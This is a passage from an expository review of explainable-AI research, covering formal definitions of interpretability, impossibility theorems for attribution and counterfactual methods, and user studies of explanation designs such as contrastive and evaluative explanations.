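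*Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, argues that the approach could in principle apply to any prediction task, whereas formal XAI handles only classification. It too reports results only on synthetic benchmarks.

### An explanation for a particular observer

Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, object that the earlier categorical theory has no practical measure of interpretability and leaves out the person receiving the explanation. Francesco Giannini is an author of both papers. In the newer framework, model B explains model A for an observer if B is close enough to A and no more complex. The observer gives each building block a complexity score, and a model's complexity is the sum of its blocks' scores. When A and B have the same inputs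 and classes, the distance between them is how often they disagree, a standard measure of faithfulness.

The framework predicts a minimum rate of disagreement between a network and some simplified models of it. Suppose a network gives the same answer wherever a digit appears in an image, but a simpler model sometimes changes its answer when the digit moves. The two must then disagree on some images, at a rate of at least half the share of image-and-movement pairs for which the simpler model changes its answer.

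It can also rank models. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Colombini and colleagues compared a large network with simpler models, including one that looks for 98 small patches cut from training images. They used two imaginary observers, one who counts parameters and one who counts non-linear steps.

| Model | Parameters | Non-linear steps | Accuracy | Agreement with large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
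| Large network | 228,010 | 37,578 | 97.8% | – |
| Patch model | 990 | 100 | 92.2% | 89.3% |
| Network with no hidden layer | 7,850 | 10 | 91.8% | 90.9% |

The first observer finds the patch model about eight times simpler than the network with no hidden layer, and the second finds it ten times more complex. Colombini and colleagues intend this dependence on the observer and call the choice of complexity scores "completely arbitrary". But the dependence means the framework can't settle a dispute between observers about which model explains better.

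The count of 990 also looks too low. It equals 98 patches times ten digits plus ten constants, so it leaves out the pixels in the patches, which a person would have to look at to understand the model. The experiment had no human participants and didn't compare other explanation methods. The simpler models also learned from the correct labels instead of the large network's answers, so the experiment tested them only indirectly as explanations of that network.

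### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn from explanations to models that people can understand directly. They argue that existing definitions don't help anyone to design such a model. Their own definition, called inference equivariance, says that a model m is interpretable to a user with reasoning h if, for every input x,

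τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

where τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. A loan officer might translate the refused application into "low income, high debt, two missed payments" and predict a refusal. The network computes 0.38, which also translates into a refusal. The model is fully interpretable to the officer if the two routes agree for every application, and partly interpretable if they agree for some.

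The equation resembles the one for causal abstraction, but it compares only final answers. A user who adds three numbers in a different order from the network would still satisfy it. Barbiero and colleagues also accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. The translation could even include the network's decision, by turning each application into "one that the network approves" or "one that the network refuses", which would leave the user nothing to predict. Sutter and colleagues found much the same problem with unrestricted maps between algorithms and networks.

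Barbiero and colleagues use a definition of "concept" to restrict translations. A concept pairs some descriptions with the objects that fit them, so that each determines the other. For example, the description "red" goes with all red objects. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same, so "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum" ("one").

Concepts are also meant to make the test practical. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible versions, which is too many to check (though far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, contrary to the paper's claim). If ten yes-or-no concepts capture everything relevant to the task, there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

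The paper's main theorem states that checking takes fewer steps than going through every input if and only if a smaller set of concepts retains the relevant information and the translation is sound. The "if" part is right, but it assumes that the model recognises the concepts correctly, which may be the hardest thing to check. The "only if" part assumes that people have to check every combination. But if an officer's rule and the bank's formula are both known to be linear, agreement on four suitably chosen applications proves that they always agree, without reducing the three features to fewer concepts.

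The recommended design converts the input into a few concepts, matches these to the user's concepts, and then combines them in simple steps that each use few inputs. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts such as "red" and base their output on them, already have much of this structure. They let a user correct a wrongly predicted concept and see how the output changes.

Even this design requires information from outside the definition. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose labels for "zero" and "one" are swapped, but which still correctly predicts whether a digit is even. A translation that swaps the labels back passes the test, so people need extra information, such as labelled examples, to give the model's concepts their ordinary names. Barbiero and colleagues provide a software library for building such models, but the main text reports no experiments. They also call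 their definition "not universal".

### Four symmetries

By January 2026 the programme had become more ambitious. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) admit that predicting a model's output isn't enough to make it interpretable. They add three conditions to predictability and call all four "symmetries", meaning transformations that preserve some structure. A model must meet all four to be interpretable to a user.

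| Symmetry | Requirement | Examples of what it excludes | Designs it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the output | Models whose output the user can't predict | None in particular |
| Information invariance | The model keeps only the information the task needs | Feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP | Sparse decision trees, compressed representations |
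| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts mean the same as the user's | Decision trees that work on single pixels | Concept bottleneck models |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form that the user can reason about | Sparse autoencoders, concept models that end in a deep network | Linear models, models in which a higher input never lowers the output |

An example of the last condition is a model whose output is probably 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce it, but a researcher who can also handle a sum with a kink can. The model is therefore interpretable only to the researcher.

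Unlike the 2023 theory, these conditions rule out popular methods, but the reasons are sometimes weak. Barbiero and colleagues reject feature attribution because it works with the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a smaller set that contains everything relevant. This objection is sensible for an image with thousands of pixels, but the bank's formula has only three inputs, all meaningful. The result depends on all three, so the only way to reduce them without losing information is to do part of the sum in advance. Also, SHAP describes a model, and it can be useful even if that model fails the conditions.

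The categorical part of the paper treats matching a model's concepts to a user's, intervening on concepts, and working out counterfactuals as forms of Bayesian updating, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence. A single algorithm could in principle handle all three tasks, which would be a practical benefit of the shared formalism, but the paper doesn't demonstrate this. It also hypothesizes that four symmetries are enough, and calls on other researchers to show formally that existing criteria for interpretability follow from them. It doesn't test experimentally whether models that meet the conditions are easier to understand than models that don't.

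Kevin Murphy, the author of a standard machine learning textbook, wrote in 2023 that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their symmetries refer to a particular user, so the definition can vary between people while its mathematical form stays the same. But they treat the user's ways of reasoning as known. To apply the definition at the bank, someone would first have to find out what kinds of rules the loan officers can follow, and the paper gives no method for this.

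## Theorems on what no explanation method can do

A definition of explanation may also require too much. Since 2022, several research teams have proved that no method can meet certain combinations of reasonable requirements. However, each proof depends on stated premises, and someone who gives up one premise can usually keep the rest.

### Attributions and changed inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. The first, the sum property, is that the attributions for an input x add up to the model's output for x minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. The second, a narrow form of linearity, applies when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features. Each feature then gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

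With only one feature, the sum property alone determines the attribution. If the baseline is 0, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, then the attribution at x = 1 is 1. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² meet these conditions, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output of the first to 1.1 and decreases the output of the second to 0.88. A user who knows only the attribution can't tell whether raising x slightly will increase or decrease the output.

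To generalise this, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone carrying out a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the output responds to small changes in one feature, for instance that the score rises with income or that it falls. The user then chooses between them by any rule based on the attributions, perhaps with some coin-flipping. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both calculated for the least favourable model. For every rule,

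specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin already gets 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule beats guessing.

The proof shows that a model can combine any behaviour near x with any attribution. Changing the model only outside the region near x shifts the baseline average, which can move the attribution to any chosen value. A model that is increasing at x can therefore have the same attribution as one that is decreasing there.

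This requires that a feature vary continuously around x and that some baseline inputs lie outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which ordinary training may not produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary networks on eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and calculated attributions for 20 test inputs. They then changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to test whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it.

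SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over nearby inputs) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods performed close to the level of guessing.

The test of direction treated a higher attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, which put SHAP at a disadvantage unrelated to the theorem. The refused loan applicant's income has a SHAP score of −0.04 because the applicant earns less than average, even though more income would raise the model's output. With a linear model, anyone who knows the average can correct for this, but the test did not. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, because no value can then fall below the baseline. The theorem allows for any such correction.

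Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs a feature with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either in force or not. But the honours student's score of zero shows that the inference can fail for yes-or-no features too.

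One way around this is to give up the sum property and use gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients always show whether a model responds to a small enough change. This is true for any single model, but no one size of change is small enough for every model, because a model can be flat at x and steep right beside it.

A more reliable approach is to define the question precisely and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, whereas SHAP remains unreliable even with such a limit. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. With about 20,000 runs, the auditor would detect such a response over 90 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number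 of features, so the method suits narrow questions.

### What an explanation rules out

The difficulty extends beyond methods with the sum property. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a person considers possible. They first keep only the models that give the observed prediction, then only those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other inputs.

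| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slopes that can't change quickly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchors rule with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Some input with a different output | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function that can't change quickly |

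SHAP's scores for x depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can therefore make almost any predictions on the other inputs and still have the same scores. This result is the most surprising one, because SHAP's scores do depend on inputs far from x.

Günther and colleagues conclude that the problem is the attempt to explain arbitrarily complex models this way, not the particular algorithms. Their standard is strict, though, because it counts only the models that an explanation rules out. A person who knows that training tends to produce smooth functions could learn something from a gradient even if it ruled out no models.

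Developers can meet even this standard by supplying extra information, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output changes, or by offering a guarantee. An Anchors rule without exceptions is informative even for trees of any depth, because it guarantees the output for a whole region of inputs. The closest input with a different output is also informative, because it guarantees that all closer inputs have the same output as the original.

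### No best method for every neighbourhood

Users might hope to avoid these problems by finding the best attribution method. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that there isn't one unless users first specify which changes to the input they care about. They describe eight methods, including LIME, SHAP's general-purpose estimator and Integrated Gradients, as ways of fitting a simple model g to the original model f around an input:

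g* = the g in G with the lowest average loss over a neighbourhood of x

Here G is the set of simple models allowed, usually linear, and the loss measures how far g is from f. The methods differ in their loss and their neighbourhood. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, Integrated Gradients scales the input down towards zero, and LIME switches features off.

Suppose f(x) = x² and someone wants an explanation at x = 1. The gradient there is 2, so the tangent line is 2x − 1. This line is accurate near x = 1. At x = 1.1, it gives 1.20, while f is 1.21. At x = 3, it gives 5, while f is 9. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1 and gets 1, which is correct for that interval.

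According to the theorem, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in another, with an error at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any model in G could achieve over all inputs. This is because every g in G has an error at least that large at some input, and so fits badly in any neighbourhood containing that input. The result is weaker than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem that attributions can fail at the very input the user asked about.

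Han and colleagues also explained a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were among the best at identifying unimportant features in tests that set features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad were best in tests that added random noise instead. Which method does best in a test of faithfulness can therefore depend on how the test changes the features.

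The theorem does not apply if f belongs to G, because one explanation can then be right everywhere. For other models, users can choose the neighbourhood first, and the best explanation is then the g that fits best there. They can also allow richer explanations, which reduces the unavoidable error.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that attributing a model's output to groups of inputs can eliminate errors that are unavoidable when each input gets its own attribution. Take f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Switching on either input alone adds 0, but switching on both adds 1. Attributions a and b for the two inputs should therefore satisfy a = 0, b = 0 and a + b = 1, which is impossible, and the errors total at least 1 for any a and b. Giving the pair a single attribution of 1 eliminates the error.

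You et al. calculate that when an explanation gives each feature one number, its minimum error on larger products grows exponentially with the number of features. The error arises because the function multiplies the features, although they attribute it to correlation between them. They also prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups of features to reach zero error. However, someone has to read and understand the groups, and a complicated function may need many.

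### Rankings that change with retraining

The results so far concern one trained model, but developers often retrain models, and the explanations may change. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by importance and make three demands:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
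- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the sum property.)

Suppose a bank's data includes salary and total income, which are collinear, meaning they rise and fall almost together. One training run produces a model that relies more on salary, and another produces one that relies more on total income. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say salary above total income. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for both models. But a faithful ranking for the second model puts total income above salary, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

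The argument requires only that two models rank a pair of features differently. Collinearity makes this likely but isn't necessary. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each should rank higher in about half of the trained models.

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common such reversals are. They trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each dataset and compared SHAP rankings for pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a pair unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10 per cent) disagreed with the majority.

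| Features in dataset | Datasets | With at least one unstable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 or more | 43 | 40 (93%) |
| All | 77 | 52 (68%) |

Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. However, a small sample can also make stable pairs look unstable. If each model had a 5 per cent chance of reversing a pair, at least three of the 20 would do so about 8 per cent of the time. A dataset with many features has many pairs, so at least one could easily pass the threshold by chance. The survey is good evidence that reversals are common, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

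Features are likely to swap places in a ranking only when they are both correlated and about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order didn't change because age contributed about three times as much.

Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 per cent of the refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

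The demand to give up depends on the explanation's purpose. An applicant refused by one model needs to know about that model, so the explanation should give up stability. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease can't rely on a ranking that another random seed would reverse. Caraker and colleagues recommend that such users give up completeness. Their method averages SHAP values over many retrained models and treats interchangeable features as tied. On a German credit dataset, averaging over 25 models reduced the reversal rate for one pair of features from 40 per cent to zero. But this average may not describe the model that refused the applicant.

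### Counterfactuals that always exist

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing credit among features, but they have conflicts of their own. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine axioms for methods that produce them. They identify seven sets of axioms that no method can satisfy for every model, and prove that some method satisfies every combination these results don't exclude. Their example is a model that decides where to take a friend, based on the weather and the friend's favourite activity:

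| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

One kind of counterfactual, which Amgoud and Cooper call a necessary reason, identifies something about the actual case without which the decision would have been different. When the model chooses the beach on a hot day, the heat is a necessary reason, because the model never chooses the beach in other weather. A method might be designed to give a necessary reason for every case and guarantee that any change to the feature values in that reason would change the decision.

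On a freezing day, no method can do this for a friend who likes reading. The model would still choose the cinema if only the weather changed to mild, or if only the friend's preference changed to climbing. Changing both doesn't guarantee a different decision either, because the model also chooses the cinema for a skier in mild weather.

The other kind, a sufficient reason, is a new fact that would have changed the decision whatever the other facts were. For the reader on a freezing day, hot weather is a sufficient reason because it rules out the cinema whatever the friend likes. Such a reason doesn't always exist. A network that computes XOR outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. Changing either input alone to 1 changes the output to 1, but neither change guarantees that output, because two 1s also give 0.

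A method can always provide an answer if the change only has to work in this particular case. If the reader preferred skiing, the model would send them to the mountain on this freezing day, although it sends skiers to the cinema in mild weather. Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce this weaker kind of reason. The advice that the refused loan applicant needs €6,000 less debt is another example, because it would fail if the applicant's income also fell.

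Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual. They suggest that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter. But the refused applicant has no guaranteed necessary reason, because any features the bank named could change for the worse, with more debt or less income, and the bank would still refuse. Developers therefore have to choose between a method that sometimes gives no answer and one that always gives an answer, but one that may not carry over to other cases.

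### The length of a fully faithful explanation

A more general result applies to every kind of explanation, including those in ordinary language. In the first section, the full derivation of the loan score was perfectly faithful but far too long to help anyone. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, turn this conflict between faithfulness and length into an inequality. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, for any question and answer,

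surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the answer

All three quantities are in bits. Surprise is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the answer, so it is low for correct answers if the model performs well. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning a fixed program could use it to calculate the model's probabilities for that question to any precision. The answer's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question.

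The inequality holds because the explanation can help compress the answer. Anyone who knows the model's probabilities can give short codes to likely answers, and an answer's code needs about as many bits as its surprise. The explanation and the code together can reproduce the answer, so their total length can't be much less than that of the shortest program that does so.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all occur together: a complex task, a model that performs well, a completely faithful explanation, and an explanation short enough for people to understand. For most uses of large models, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the behaviour that matters. Another option is to use a simpler model and accept some loss of performance.

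The inequality is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Suppose an answer has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The explanation must then be at least about 800 bits long, or little more than 100 characters of plain text. An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the answer. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer. It sets no useful limit for a bank's decision to lend or refuse, which is a single bit.

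An explanation of the whole model would have to account for its answers to every question. Applying the same reasoning to a long list of questions together can give a much higher minimum, which better supports Suzuki and Wang's conclusion. But they consider only completely faithful explanations, and leave open how short a slightly inaccurate one could be. They advise policymakers to assume that explanations of AI will always be incomplete. That is reasonable for a large language model, but not for the bank's three-term formula, which is short and exact.

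### The room left for a single foundation

Together, these theorems rule out any foundation that includes one of the incompatible sets of demands and is meant to cover every model. For example, XAI cannot be based on attributions that have both the sum property and linearity and are also guaranteed to show how every neural network responds to a changed input.

A shared definition of explanation is still possible if it leaves out at least one demand from each set. The theorems don't determine which demand to drop, and the loan applicant and the scientist have good reasons to choose differently. Researchers could agree on a definition that leaves this choice to the user, but it would settle fewer disputes about which explanation is better.

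The prospects for a shared formalism look better, and none of the theorems here rules one out. To prove that no method can do something, researchers must define exactly what counts as a method. Han and colleagues' formula covers eight attribution methods, and Amgoud and Cooper's axioms classify almost every existing counterfactual method. Nobody has yet combined these frameworks. Explanations are simple models fitted to a neighbourhood in one, sets of feature values in another, and strings of characters in Suzuki and Wang's.

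Caraker and colleagues compare their result to Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no way of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Researchers still use Arrow's framework to compare voting systems, though it does not identify one that is best in every respect.

A shared test of correctness would have to depend on the question being asked. Han and colleagues' experiments show that the best method can depend on how the inputs are altered, so a test can't rank methods fairly unless it specifies the changes of interest. Once it does, the model's own responses to those changes are the correct answers, and researchers can check explanations from any theory against them.

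## Explanations designed from psychology, tested on people

An explanation can describe a model correctly without helping a loan officer judge applications better. Theories of how people explain things to each other might help, and several research teams have used them to design explanations, which they then tested on volunteers.

The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on what the comparison group saw. Suppose a bank's officers make better decisions when the network's recommendation comes with a contrastive explanation. If the comparison group saw the recommendation alone, the result shows only that this explanation is better than none. If the comparison group saw a SHAP table, the result shows that the contrastive explanation worked better than the table, but perhaps only because it was shorter or used words instead of numbers. To attribute the improvement to the theory, researchers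 need a comparison group whose explanations have the same format and length and lack only the feature that matters according to the theory.

Few experiments include such a group. In those that do, explanations based on psychology have had a small advantage on some tasks and none on others, and they haven't stopped people from following bad advice.

### Explanations compared with none

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and whether the job was part-time, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Some also got help from a simple statistical model. The model's recommendation was its estimate of the probability, and its evidence was a list of SHAP values for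 and against a high income, shown as bar charts and explained in words.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the true answer, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The model scored 0.178.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
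| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Comparing the second and fourth rows shows the effect of adding an explanation. It added 16 seconds per estimate and brought no measurable gain. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.154), but each person made only four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned three of the strangers' characteristics on average, while those with AI mentioned two or fewer. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI relied on it for some of the thinking.

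Kornowicz calls the overall results of earlier experiments mixed, citing Schemmer and colleagues among others. Kornowicz also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that recommendations improved decisions but that adding explanations did not improve them further, and Lai and Tan, who found that highlighting the relevant words in a text helped people slightly, even without a recommendation. A meta-analysis, which pools many such experiments, can estimate the average effect of an explanation, but it can't show whether psychological theory makes a difference unless someone first sorts the explanations by how their designers arrived at them.

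An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Two experiments, each with 45 participants, compared contrastive rules, contrastive examples and no explanation for advice from a fictitious insulin adviser. In one, the rules helped people identify the factor behind a piece of advice, but neither kind of explanation helped them predict what the adviser would recommend in a new situation. In the other, the adviser was wrong a third of the time. Both kinds of explanation made people follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. Each group had only about 15 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit, although they were large enough to detect that explanations made people follow the advice more often.

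### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, whose survey brought much of the psychology of explanation into XAI, came to see recommendations as part of the problem, because people tend to accept or reject them without considering the alternatives. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people rule out unlikely options, then gives them evidence for and against whichever hypothesis they want to examine. It doesn't necessarily recommend anything. A loan officer who thinks an applicant will repay could look at the evidence for and against repayment, then do the same for default. The proposal draws on psychological research suggesting that decision-makers first narrow their options by intuition, then look for the pros and cons of the rest.

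Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working tool. They measured how far a fact x supports a hypothesis h by its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If 40 per cent of borrowers who default have missed two payments, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay, two missed payments have a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of default. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

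They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price it referred to. The last group saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
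|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence alone, price not named | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

The last group had the best Brier score, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer than the others. However, they saw evidence about three prices and the others about only one, so the extra information may have helped them more than the match with human reasoning. A group that saw the prediction and the evidence for all three prices would have helped to separate these two effects. Simply hiding the prediction also reduced agreement with the model's mistakes (second row). The scores were poor in absolute terms, since anyone who gave every answer with 50 per cent confidence would have scored 0.25 and beaten the average of all three groups.

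The choice of houses also matters, because the model was wrong on half of them, which favours people who ignore it. If the rates in the table held for a model that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, people who saw its prediction would follow wrong advice or reject right advice in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 27 per cent for people who saw evidence for all three prices. At these rates, the evidence-based approach does better only if the model is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. People might behave differently with a more reliable model.

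In a follow-up with 95 new participants, Le and colleagues asked people to explain their answers. Those who saw evidence for all three prices relied on it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when it was evenly balanced. But for one house whose true price was high, the evidence clearly favored a medium price, and everyone in that group answered "medium". People can therefore rely too much on evidence even when they get no recommendation.

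Kornowicz tested the same proposal in the last row of the earlier table. Participants had to click to see the evidence for or against a high income. Kornowicz predicted that this group would make the best estimates, but it had the worst average score. Only 57 of its 91 members opened all the evidence. The difference from the other groups wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the approach does harm, but it doesn't support the claim that it helps either.

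The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz's participants saw none until they asked for it, which is closer to Miller's idea of leaving people in control. The income task had only two possible answers, so evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one, and participants had less to explore than in the house-price task, which had three. Miller intended the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, such as a medical diagnosis, but neither experiment tested specialists on decisions of that kind.

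### A contrast with the likely mistake

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, the alternative the user has in mind, and most systems can't tell what that is. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predict the foil by training a second model on the choices of people who had no help. The task was to pick the best of seven forms of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests Pilates, and the second model predicts that most people would choose resistance training. A program then finds where the two exercises differ, and a language model explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

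The usual kind of explanation, which Buçinca and colleagues call "unilateral", would justify Pilates on its own merits, citing its intensity, its benefits and Natalie's liking for indoor group activities. They compared it with three kinds of contrastive explanation in an experiment with 628 people. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help from an AI that was right 71 per cent of the time, then five more alone. Learning was measured by scores on the last five questions, adjusted for scores on the first five.

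| What participants saw | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |

People learned more from a contrast with the predicted choice than from a one-sided explanation. The averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35), or 0.4 of a question out of five. While the AI was helping, the two groups made equally accurate choices and were equally likely to follow its mistakes.

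One group saw a random exercise as the foil, a control that most experiments lack. Their explanations had the same layout and also compared two options, so only the choice of foil differed. This group scored 6 percentage points lower than the group that saw the predicted choice, which suggests that anticipating people's mistakes matters more than the contrastive format. But the difference (d = 0.26) was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09). The control is also imperfect, because a random exercise may differ from the AI's choice in more respects and so need a longer explanation.

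The results fit the theory less well for people who chose first and then saw their own choice as the foil. If contrastive explanations work by correcting the listener's actual misconception, this condition should have been the best. It was only 4 points better than the one-sided explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that people who already agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation, since there was nothing to contrast. Participants in this condition also disliked being corrected, and felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted choice.

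The comparison between participants with and without AI help is the least reliable. Buçinca and colleagues removed participants who scored below 20 per cent or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups that had AI help, which would tend to raise those groups' averages. This shouldn't affect the comparisons between kinds of explanation, where the filter was the same. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so it can't show how much the one-sided explanation added to the suggestion.

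### The same reason in different words

Psychologists have found that a counterfactual makes people think about both what happened and what might have happened, while a plain causal statement makes them think mainly about what happened. A counterfactual explanation might therefore teach people more about a model than a causal explanation with the same content. Researchers can test this with explanations of almost equal length. For example, an app that estimates whether someone may legally drive after drinking could tell a user either "If you hadn't eaten, you would have been over the limit" or "You were under the limit because you had eaten".

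*Features of Explainability* (2022) used this kind of comparison. People who received counterfactual explanations were more satisfied with the app and trusted it more, but they were no better at predicting its decisions than people who received causal ones.

Celar, in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, tested whether it matters if people are predicting an app's decisions or making their own. Participants studied 16 of an app's decisions with explanations, then judged 16 new cases without help. Half used the drink-driving app, and the rest used an app that applied the same rules to the safety of unfamiliar chemicals. In the experiment on predicting the app's decisions, which had 177 participants, people again rated counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted no better with them. Familiarity made more difference than the wording of the explanations. People were right 66 per cent of the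 time about drinking and 56 per cent about chemicals, where guessing would give 50.

In another experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had seen counterfactuals were more often right, but only when the decisions of the app they had learned from were correct.

Even this result is weaker when safe and unsafe cases are considered separately. People who had seen counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more accurate than those who had seen causal explanations when driving or handling the chemical was safe, but about 8 points less accurate when it was unsafe. They said yes more often in both situations, so some of their advantage may come from a greater willingness to go ahead. Their additional mistakes were dangerous ones, because they said yes when the activity was unsafe.

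### Bayesian teaching

Each of these designs takes one idea from psychology. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) propose a theory meant to cover all of XAI. It treats explaining as teaching, in which someone selects evidence to move a learner's beliefs towards a particular conclusion. They argue that any explanation method has four components: the conclusion to be explained, the medium (such as examples or highlighted pixels), a model of the learner, and a model of the teacher.

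The theory assumes that the learner revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The teacher then selects a set of evidence D with a probability proportional to how strongly the learner would believe the intended conclusion y after seeing it:

P_teacher(D | y) ∝ P_learner(y | D)

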